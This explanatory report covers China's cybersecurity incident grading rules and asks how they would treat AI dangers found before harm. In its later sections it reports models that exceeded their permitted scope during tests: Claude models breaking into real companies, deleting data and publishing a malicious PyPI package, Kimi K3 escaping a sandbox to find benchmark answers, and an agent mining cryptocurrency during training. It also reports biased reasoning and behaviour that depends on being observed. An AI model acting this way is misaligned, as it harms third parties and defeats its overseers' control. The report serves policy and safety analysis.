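# Grading AI dangers that have not yet caused harm under China's cybersecurity incident rules

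## How do Chinese rules grade a cybersecurity incident?

Chinese regulators sort cybersecurity incidents into four levels: especially major (特别重大), major (重大), relatively major (较大) and general (一般). The level determines whether the affected organisation has to report the incident to the government, and how quickly. The organisation grades the incident mainly by the damage: how long a system was down, how many people lost a service, how many personal records leaked and how much money the incident cost. This method, consequence-based grading, rates an event's severity by the harm it has already done. In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee extended the method to generative AI services, which produce text, images or other content on request.

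Developers discover some AI dangers before anyone is harmed, so a method that measures damage has little to measure. A latent hazard (隐患) is a defect or condition that could lead to harm but has not. A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either because someone stopped it or by luck. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would enable serious harm if a person misused it or the model acted on its own. Latent misalignment is a tendency in a model to act against its developer's intentions that has not yet caused harm in use. To rank such cases by severity, a regulator would need either to broaden the existing categories or to adopt a forward-looking risk grade based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is.

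### Three documents and their legal force

Two bodies wrote the rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and receives reports of cybersecurity incidents. TC260 is the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards.

The grading method comes from a national standard, *GB/T 20986-2023* (2023), whose main drafters include Wang Lianqiang, Wang Xinjie and Guo Qiquan. TC260 proposed it, and China's market regulator and standards administration issued it on 23 May 2023, effective 1 December. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. The drafters' employers included security companies, a phone maker, power-grid operators and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Their stated aims were to help organisations collect and share data on incidents, judge severity, and automate reporting and response.

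The standard sorts incidents by kind into ten categories, up from seven in the 2007 version, and separately grades them by severity. The categories include malicious programs, cyberattacks, data security incidents, equipment failures and force majeure, and one of the new ones covers latent hazards. Some subtypes already fit AI systems well. For example, "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from, became a listed subtype of data security incident in 2023.

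The second document, the CAC's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, is the binding one. The CAC issued the measures on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) describes them as an implementing regulation. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide for Japanese companies in China, places them below three statutes that already required reporting: the Personal Information Protection Law, the Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law. The measures specify who must report, to whom, when and about what. They set no penalties of their own, as the law firm DLA Piper points out, so an operator that fails to report faces punishment under the statutes.

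Those statutes have become harsher. JETRO reports that under the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, regulators can fine a company up to 10 million yuan and a responsible individual up to 1 million for failing to protect a network, with the highest fines reserved for the most serious consequences. Regulators can also now fine an operator simply for neglecting its basic security duties, whereas before they could do so only if the operator had refused to correct the fault or the neglect had led to harm.

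The CAC appended a grading guide to the measures, with numerical thresholds for each level. Article 12 names GB/T 20986-2023 as the guide's basis, so a voluntary standard now shapes a duty that applies to every network operator. According to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, network operators include the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services, whatever their industry. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public is therefore a network operator.

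The third document deals with AI directly. TC260's secretariat issued it on 15 September 2025 in a series that China Law & Practice calls, in English, *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025). Documents in this series explain how to apply standards, and they rank one step below a national standard and two below a regulation. Digital Policy Alert, in *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025), records that TC260 prepared the guide to help carry out the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, China's main regulation on such services. An AI provider therefore has to read both the CAC's incident measures, which bind it as a network operator, and TC260's guide, which advises it on how to handle an emergency in an AI service.

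### What counts as an incident

An event can be graded only if it meets the legal definition of an incident, which requires harm. In Zhong Lun's translation of Article 12, a cybersecurity incident is an event that "causes harm to networks and information systems or to the data and business applications" within them and also has adverse effects on the nation, society or the economy. *GB/T 20986-2023* uses almost the same wording.

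Article 12 also lists the possible causes of an incident: human factors, network attacks, vulnerabilities or hidden dangers, defects and failures in software or hardware, force majeure, and other factors. "Hidden dangers" is the usual translation of 隐患, which means a latent hazard. The definition therefore treats a hazard as a possible cause of an incident. An unpatched flaw in a hospital's booking system can cause an incident, but on a plain reading it is not itself an incident until something has gone wrong with the bookings. The definition does not mention the probability of harm, or how much harm an event might have done if it had continued.

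The officials who explained the measures had familiar threats in mind. When the measures were released, Yan Hanbing, deputy chief engineer of the national computer emergency response centre, cited frequent data breaches and increasingly sophisticated attacks on key Chinese institutions by organised hacking groups. The requirement of harm is easy to apply to such events, because a successful theft of data is enough to meet it.

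### Three factors, four levels

Under the standard, a grader weighs the affected object, business loss and social harm. The affected object is whatever the incident struck, and the standard sets three levels of importance for it. Business loss is damage to the work the object supports, including damage to important data and sensitive personal information. Social harm is damage outside the organisation.

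The standard's predecessor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the category and classification of Information security incidents* (2007), shows most clearly how the factors combine. The affected object was always an information system, rated especially important, important or ordinary. Losses had four degrees, from especially severe down to small. An especially severe loss made an incident especially major if the system was especially important, major if it was important, and relatively major if it was ordinary. A milder loss also lowered the level, so a severe loss, one degree below the worst, to an especially important system was a major incident. An incident could also reach each level through its effect on society alone, so one with an especially grave effect on society was especially major whatever kind of system it had started in.

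The 2023 revision renamed all three factors. "Information system" became "affected object", "system loss" became "business loss", and "social impact" became "social harm". The first change matters for AI because an object can be a service or a body of data as well as a machine. The other two shift the focus from the computer to the people and businesses that depend on it. If anything, they tie the method more closely to consequences, since "harm" is narrower than "impact".

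The CAC's grading guide has a similar structure. For each of the three upper levels, it gives general descriptions followed by numerical thresholds. For example, an incident is especially major if important networks suffer especially severe losses that cause widespread paralysis, or if core data, important data or a massive amount of personal information is lost, stolen, altered or forged in a way that poses an especially serious threat to national security and social stability. ("Important data" and "core data" are legal terms for data whose leakage could endanger the country, core data being the more sensitive.) The next level down uses the same descriptions with weaker adjectives. Meeting any one condition is ordinarily enough to qualify for a level, and an incident is graded at the highest level for which it qualifies. The general level has no numerical thresholds and covers all remaining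 incidents.

### The thresholds

The figures below come from the English translation of the final guide in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Each is a minimum, so an incident that exactly reaches it counts. Critical information infrastructure means networks, in fields such as energy, transport and finance, whose failure would seriously endanger the country.

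| Condition | Especially major | Major | Relatively major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure stops entirely | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Main functions of such infrastructure stop | 24 hours | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Government portals or key news sites are unreachable | 24 hours (provincial portals and central news sites) | 6 hours (city portals and provincial news sites) | 2 hours (city portals and provincial news sites) |
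| Share of residents affected | 50% of a province | 50% of a prefecture-level city | 30% of a prefecture-level city |
| People whose utilities, transport, medical care, shopping or other daily needs suffer | 10 million | 1 million (probable figure) | 100,000 |
| People whose personal information leaks | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Direct economic loss | 100 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
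| Reposts of illegal content after an attacker alters a site | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Views of such content | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Morgan Lewis gives the same threshold, 10 million people, for both the major and especially major levels, so this measure would not distinguish them. The CAC's December 2023 draft, *网络安全事件分级指南* ("Guide to grading cybersecurity incidents"), gave 1 million for the major level, which fits the tenfold steps from 100,000 to 10 million. The higher figure is probably a translation error.

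The draft still circulates, and several of its other figures are out of date. The CAC made the infrastructure thresholds stricter in the final text. A complete stoppage now counts as relatively major after 10 minutes instead of 30, and as major after one hour instead of two. The CAC loosened the thresholds for the share of residents who must be affected, raising them from 30% to 50% of a province at the top level and from 10% to 30% of a city at the third. The thresholds for leaked records and lost money did not change. JETRO's table from February 2026 still gives the draft's 30 minutes and two hours for infrastructure at the third level, while DLA Piper and Morgan Lewis both give 10 and 30 minutes. English names for the levels also differ. DLA Piper uses "major" for the third level, which is called "relatively major" here.

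Every row in the table measures something that has already happened. An operator can establish the hours of outage, the number of records leaked and the yuan lost from its logs and accounts, sometimes within the few hours it has before it must report. This helps in an emergency, because engineers who disagree about how dangerous a situation might become can still agree on how long the servers have been down.

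The guide does grade some incidents by the threat they pose. For core and important data, the level depends on how seriously a leak or theft threatens national security and social stability. This is a judgment about the future, but it begins only after somebody has leaked, stolen, altered or forged the data. The list for each level ends with a looser clause covering other cybersecurity incidents that pose a threat to, or have an impact on, national security, social order, economic development or the public interest. Morgan Lewis joins threat and impact with "or", so a threat alone would be enough. The Chinese text of the *网络安全事件分级指南* has only a list comma between them, which a reader could take as "and". On either reading, the clause applies only to incidents, so it still requires harm.

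### What a level triggers

An operator must report an incident of the relatively major level or above. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, a full translation of the measures, sets out three deadlines:

- one hour where the incident involves critical information infrastructure, with reports to the department that protects that sector and to the police;
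- two hours for central government bodies and the units directly under them, which report to their own cyberspace affairs office;
- four hours for every other network operator, which reports to the CAC's office in its province.

For incidents at the two highest levels, the department responsible for critical infrastructure then has half an hour to inform the national authorities, and the other recipients have one hour.

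The report must name the organisation and the system, and describe the time, place, type and level of the incident, its impact, and what the operator has done about it. In a ransomware case, it must also state the ransom demanded. It also covers the likely cause, clues to the attacker, planned next steps, and how the incident may develop and what further harm it could do. The measures therefore require a forecast, but only from operators whose incident has already reached the reporting threshold. An operator that cannot establish everything in time may send the basic facts first. CBL Translations gives the deadline for the rest as 24 hours and JETRO gives it as 72, while Zhong Lun says only that the rest should follow in a timely manner.

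The operator sends a closing report through the same channel within 30 days of finishing its response. In it, the operator analyzes the causes, the emergency measures, the harm, who bears responsibility, what it has corrected, and the lessons. Late or false reporting that leads to serious consequences brings heavier punishment. An operator that prepared well and reported on time may receive lighter treatment.

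The measures do not require companies to report general incidents, although DLA Piper cautions that other laws may. JETRO thinks a typical Japanese company in China is unlikely to have a relatively major incident, because such companies hold too little important data and too few personal records. But a popular AI service with tens of millions of users could pass the threshold for leaked personal information through one badly configured database.

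### What the generative AI guide keeps and changes

TC260 based its AI guide on the existing scheme. According to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), the guide sorts incidents using the method in section 5.1 of GB/T 20986-2023 and, like the standard, has ten categories. It also keeps the standard's three grading factors, changing only the affected object, which is now an AI service and its data. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that severity depends on how important the affected service and its data are, how heavy the business losses are and how much harm society has suffered.

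Lexis China reports that the committee considered the causes of incidents, the threats behind them, the methods of attack and the harms when it set the categories. Threats therefore help determine what kind of incident an AI provider is dealing with, but they are not among the three factors that determine how serious it is.

Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024) records that the draft already had the four levels and that TC260 took comments on it for only two weeks, from 18 to 31 December 2024. The final guide sets the same threshold for urgent reporting as the CAC's measures. Providers report incidents at level 3 (relatively major) and above immediately, and handle lower-level incidents through routine reporting. The routine reporting goes somewhat beyond the measures, which require nothing for general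 incidents, though the guide is guidance and not law.

TC260's guide mostly adds material on AI content and procedure. The conditions on illegal content in the CAC's grading guide presuppose that someone has attacked and altered a website. A chatbot can produce harmful text without an attacker, and TC260 made content security one of its main categories. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) describes the cases in the draft. In one, an AI system gave out misleading medical information, and the provider moved to stop the spread and correct it. In others, systems produced biased or discriminatory material. Werner's examples for the top level are a manipulated model, or harmful output that disrupts public safety. In each of the draft's cases, the system had already produced the content.

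The procedure has four stages: preparation, monitoring and early warning, emergency handling, and review and improvement. Before an incident, providers should set up a response team, run drills, keep a knowledge base of security risks and maintain keyword libraries for filtering. During operation, they should monitor the service and set up automatic alerts. Much of the guide, as Digital Policy Alert summarizes it, covers preparing for harm and detecting it early. Its severity levels matter in two of the stages. During preparation, the provider draws up emergency measures for each category and level of incident. During emergency handling, the response team assesses the incident and decides which plan to activate.

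The amended Cybersecurity Law puts more emphasis on prevention. Its new Article 20, the law's first provision on AI, commits the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks and the supervision of AI safety. JETRO reads the article as a statement of principle that puts no direct duty on companies. The article also contains no scale for ranking the risks.

### A worked example

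Suppose an online retailer in Hangzhou runs a customer-service chatbot on a generative model. An attacker breaks in through a misconfigured database, copies the names and phone numbers of 1.2 million customers, and crashes the chatbot, which stays down for five hours. Repairs and refunds cost the retailer 3 million yuan.

The retailer first determines whether this is an incident. It is, because the attack harmed a system and the data in it, and the leak exposes many people to fraud. The retailer then considers the affected object. The chatbot belongs to a private company and is not critical information infrastructure, so the thresholds of 10 and 30 minutes do not apply, and a five-hour outage of a customer-service bot does not by itself reach any level above general. The grade could rise if customers depended on the bot to place their orders. Shopping is among the daily needs that the CAC's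 guide protects, so an interruption for 100,000 people would then count as relatively major.

The business loss of 3 million yuan is below the 5 million required for the third level, but the leak affects 1.2 million people, which is above that level's threshold of 1 million and well below the 10 million of a major incident. Meeting one condition is enough, so the incident is relatively major. The retailer must report to the CAC's office in Zhejiang province within four hours of learning of the incident, and TC260's guide also calls for an immediate report. If a contractor maintains the servers, the retailer must already have a contract that requires the contractor to tell the retailer promptly about any incident. A closing report is due within 30 days of the end of the response.

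The grade would change with the number of customers in the database. With 900,000, the incident would be general and the measures would not require a report. With 12 million, it would be major, and the provincial office would have an hour to inform Beijing.

Suppose one of the retailer's engineers finds and fixes the faulty configuration a day before the attacker would have found it. The same 1.2 million records were exposed to anyone who looked, but nobody copied them and the chatbot never went down. The Data Security Law still requires a company that discovers a security flaw to fix it at once, and the Personal Information Protection Law extends the duty to respond and notify to leaks that may occur as well as those that have. Neither duty has a severity level attached. The engineer's discovery scores zero on every CAC threshold because it involved no outage, leaked records or financial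 loss.

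## Which AI dangers have come to light before causing serious harm?

The retailer's engineer found a fault before anyone exploited it. In 2026, AI developers and government testers reported several dangers in AI models at a similarly early stage. Most of these cases involve hacking, partly because it is easy to check whether the model got into the machine.

### A Chinese model that became better at hacking

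Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026. The model is open-weight, meaning Moonshot publishes the numbers that make up the trained model (its weights), so anyone can download them and run or modify the model on their own machines. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computing power used in the last stages of training.

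During that training, Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the improvement to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, although the security tasks presumably gave it some direct practice.

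Moonshot measured the ability with an in-house test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses, as an attacker would need to do to take control.

The company then removed the security-related data from both stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. A version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the test tasks, and the filtered version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test and an open model from DeepSeek, Moonshot's Chinese rival, scored 85.7%. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed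 only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

Moonshot chose to release the filtered version. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's principle of avoiding open-weight releases that would extend the "absolute frontier" of what AI can do in cyberattacks. Moonshot judged that K3.1 Pro met this standard because it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Because the standard is relative, it allows more dangerous open models as the leading closed models become more dangerous. It also does not account for AsiaOne's point that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or update the safeguards, while Moonshot largely gives up those powers once the files have spread.

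The company also argues that the same skill helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. This is reasonable, and it means a dangerous capability differs from an ordinary software flaw, which nobody wants to keep. Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face now offers them for download. The company discovered the danger through testing, without an attack on anyone.

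The British and American governments' AI testing bodies had already examined the previous model, Kimi K3, in a joint evaluation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the tests, which included an attack on a simulated company network, divided into steps of increasing difficulty. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The leading US models averaged 28.5, and the strongest open-weight model as of June 2026 reached step 11. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

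Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has reported a problem like Moonshot's. In August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it judged its GLM-5.3 model so capable of exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. In mid-October, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. These controls would apply even if no one had yet misused the technology. The draft cites the risk to critical infrastructure and core government systems, AsiaOne reports.

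### A simulated network with no planted weakness

The strongest evidence of a dangerous capability comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the hardest range AISI has built. The designers had put a weak path into earlier ranges for models to find, but they left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a way in that the designers did not know about.

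The institute spent five months on the range. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
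| GPT-6 Astra | solved all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every run | – | – |

The quickest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do any of this on its ranges before. A model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network only in April 2026. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

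The tests were easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Still, 12 successes in 12 attempts can hardly be luck, and they show that the underlying model can carry out a long attack without human help, though not that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-guarded company.

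OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about both models. The company has a frontier safety policy, a published commitment to take set precautions when a model reaches set capability thresholds. As OpenAI defines it, the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers two abilities, either of which is enough:

- finding previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and building working exploits for them, without human intervention;
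- planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. Before the release, the company said it could not rule out that rating and expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. It then released GPT-6 Astra and, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, without making the weights of either public. AISI said its results supported the Critical rating. After those results came out, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to reassess their resilience.

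### Test runs that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, responded by searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three separate cases, found in 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026.

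All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials, got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

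Claude Mythos 5 found instructions inside the exercise for a fictional company's employees to install a software package that did not exist. It created a malicious package under that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It had needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It had first tried and failed to get money for a phone number, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to enter one of its databases.

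In one of the other two cases, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It identified the first three cases a day later, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later extended the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and Anthropic found no other case as severe. The company also tightened its monitoring, hardened its test environments and set new requirements for outside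 partners. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate all four cases with wide access to Anthropic's records and staff.

These cases lie on the border between a near-miss and a minor incident. Real companies lost control of data and credentials, and one lost records, which is enough to meet the Chinese definition's requirement of harm to systems and data. The definition also requires a wider adverse effect, which is harder to find when a few hundred database rows were affected. If a grader counted the cases as incidents, the known harm would put them near the bottom of the scale.

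Their importance as near-misses depends on how much worse they could have been. PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package, and few real programmers had reason to install it because its name came from a fictional document. A package under a popular name could have spread much further in an hour. The research model also stopped partly by chance. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it went on attacking in most of the repeats. However, Anthropic found that the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise and never tried to hide what they had done, which limited the damage they were likely to do.

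A clearer near-miss involves a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), the model exploited a configuration flaw during a British cybersecurity test and reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It did no direct harm. Constantin adds that the model was looking for a benchmark's answers online.

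### An agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

China also has a documented case from a developer's own training system. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team linked to Alibaba built ROME, a language-model agent that writes and runs code. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of severe alerts about the servers where the team was training the agent. The traffic included attempts to probe the internal network and patterns consistent with cryptocurrency mining.

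The team concluded that an agent can spontaneously begin dangerous and unauthorised activity of this kind during reinforcement learning. It also confirmed that the agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining, which raised costs and exposed the team to legal and reputational risk.

The known harm was the waste of the developer's own computing power. As with the Claude cases, a strict reader could call this a small incident. The larger danger was that an agent with access to outside systems might do the same with someone else's machines. The team's first warning came from the firewall, a general-purpose security product. The training curves, the measurements that developers normally watch while a model learns, had not alerted them.

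### From an intrusion to a tendency

Both the ROME and Claude cases also raise the question of whether the model would repeat the behaviour. If it would, the developer has found latent misalignment as well as a near-miss, and fixing the network will not remove the misalignment.

Anthropic changed its assessment of the Claude cases within six weeks. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. Their reasoning was biased, because they interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. They were also reckless, because they kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

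Anthropic changed its mind after experiments on the Mythos 5 run. Its researchers restarted the model from particular points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the run, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, which suggests that the original model's pursuit of the task had biased its judgement.

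Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. It failed mainly by not checking whether the real company was a permitted target, and clearer instructions might do much to prevent a repeat.

To find out how common the behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with the same kind of misconfiguration and no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise could not harm outsiders, so these rates measure a tendency directly, much as Moonshot's test measures a capability.

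The rates are a less clear guide to real-world behaviour. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A model's recognition that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, makes results hard to interpret. A model that behaves badly when it believes it is being tested might behave well when the stakes are real, and the reverse is also possible. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from its figures for this reason. But the original intrusions happened because models treated real systems as part of a test, so a developer cannot assume that a model will always know whether its environment is real.

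Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge that its actions might have done harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would read the reply. An investigator who relies on asking a model about its behaviour may therefore get an incomplete answer.

Anthropic had reported milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. In one simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to join in price-fixing, a practice it had earlier described as unethical. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. Even so, the company's pre-release checks did not reveal how severe Mythos 5's misalignment was. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

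AISI, an outside tester, found a comparable tendency in an OpenAI model. On 28 September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people then install, as the malicious PyPI package did. Because these attacks took place only in simulations, the finding is a purer example of latent misalignment than the Claude cases.

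### Events, repairs and certainty

The cases differ in whether an event occurred. A near-miss has a date, a place, a log and sometimes a victim, so an investigator can reconstruct it as a cybersecurity team would reconstruct a break-in. A dangerous capability involves no event outside the laboratory. Moonshot could have measured K3.1 Pro a week earlier or later and found the same danger. Latent misalignment also exists whether or not anything has happened, although an event can reveal it. The Mythos 5 run is a case of both a near-miss and latent misalignment. The upload to PyPI was the near-miss, and the 80% rate in later simulations is evidence of a tendency that persisted after the upload.

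The dangers also differ in how fully they can be fixed. Anthropic could close the internet connection in its test environment, which would have prevented all four intrusions. A capability is harder to remove because it comes from general coding skill that customers want, and Moonshot's filtering left most of it in place. OpenAI can still tighten the safeguards around GPT-6.2 Astra, but Moonshot cannot recall the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

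Retraining can reduce misalignment, but it offers less assurance than a patch does for a software flaw. An engineer can test whether a patch has closed a hole in a database, but a developer can test a retrained model only in situations that someone has thought to build. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, but it could not identify a single root cause, and the newer models still had a 30% rate of severe actions.

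Some findings are much more certain than others. Success on a hacking test proves that a model can do the task, at least under the test's conditions, but failure proves less because the model might have succeeded with a better set-up. After a near-miss, the logs can show what happened, but it is uncertain how bad it might have been. For example, nobody knows how many systems would have run the PyPI package if it had stayed up for a day. Estimates of latent misalignment are the least certain, because they depend on whether a model behaves in a simulation as it would elsewhere. Anthropic had the complete record of the Mythos 5 run from the start but still gave two different accounts of why the model acted as it did.

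## What grade would these dangers get today, and is that a mistake?

A developer in China following the current procedure would give no level to a dangerous capability or to latent misalignment. It would give a near-miss either no level or the lowest level, "general", which the CAC's measures do not require anyone to report.

The table shows where the procedure stops for four of the 2026 findings, assuming that each had been discovered at a company in China and that the grader did not use the standard's latent hazard category. Using that category might change some of the results.

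| Finding | Harm to networks or data? | Wider adverse effect? | Affected object | Business loss | Social harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability | No | No | Unclear | None | None | None |
| Kimi K3's escape from a test environment | Arguable | No | Ordinary | Almost none | None | None |
| Claude Mythos 5's malicious package | Yes | Doubtful | Ordinary | Small | Slight | General at most |
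| Claude Mythos 5's tendency to take harmful actions | No | No | Unclear | None | None | None |

### A capability found in testing

Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, but this result would get no grade today because it isn't an incident. An incident requires both harm to networks or data and a wider adverse effect. K3.1 Pro attacked programs that Moonshot had set up for it to attack, and the test harmed nothing.

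Scoring the three factors anyway would not help. A popular chatbot might score highly as an affected object, but a hacking model mainly endangers other people's systems, such as those of hospitals and banks, and nobody knows which ones an attacker would choose. Business loss and social harm are both zero. The importance of the service cannot make up for that, because in the 2007 version of the standard it only raised or lowered a level already set by the loss.

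Suppose a criminal later downloads the weights and uses the model to shut down a hospital's booking system. The hospital would grade that incident by its own losses, and each later victim would do the same. There could be hundreds of these incidents, all graded general, and the model itself would never be graded.

### A near-miss

Kimi K3's escape to the internet during a British test comes closer to the definition. *GB/T 20986-2023* defines cybersecurity as keeping a network stable and reliable and protecting the integrity, confidentiality and availability of its data. A strict grader could count the network's failure to contain the model as a loss of reliability, and therefore as harm. But the grader would still have to find an adverse effect on the nation, society or the economy, and there was none.

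The standard has suitable names for such events. Its drafters added "abnormal access" in 2023, which fits the escape, and "unauthorised resource use", which fits the ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining. A grader could therefore classify each event but not grade its severity.

The package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI comes closer to counting as an incident. Real systems ran it and the model entered one company's database, so there was harm to systems and data. A wider adverse effect is doubtful. Even if the grader accepts one, the level would be general, because the known damage is far below 1 million leaked records or 5 million yuan.

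Other Chinese rules have a lower bar for what counts as an incident. Under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's emergency plan for data security incidents, harm to the lawful rights of one person or organisation is enough. The intrusion into the database would probably qualify if the plan covered that company's data. But the ministry also grades incidents by the scope of their impact and the degree of harm, and both were small in this case.

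### A tendency

In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The legal definition covers events, so it would not cover this tendency. An operator has four hours to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but a developer becomes aware of a tendency gradually, over many runs, so it would also be hard to say when the four hours began. Anthropic took about six weeks to decide that its models were misaligned.

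Again, there is nothing to score under the factors, because no service failed and nobody outside the company was harmed. A model with the 80% rate, the newer Claude models with their 30% rate, and a model that never misbehaved would all go unscored. A regulator who had only the incident levels could not tell that one model was more dangerous than another, or that retraining had helped.

### Is a "serious threat" enough?

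The CAC's grading guide uses the word "threat" in two kinds of clause, either of which might seem to cover an event that has not caused harm. One covers important data only once somebody has leaked, stolen, altered or forged it, so a model's ability to steal such data does not qualify.

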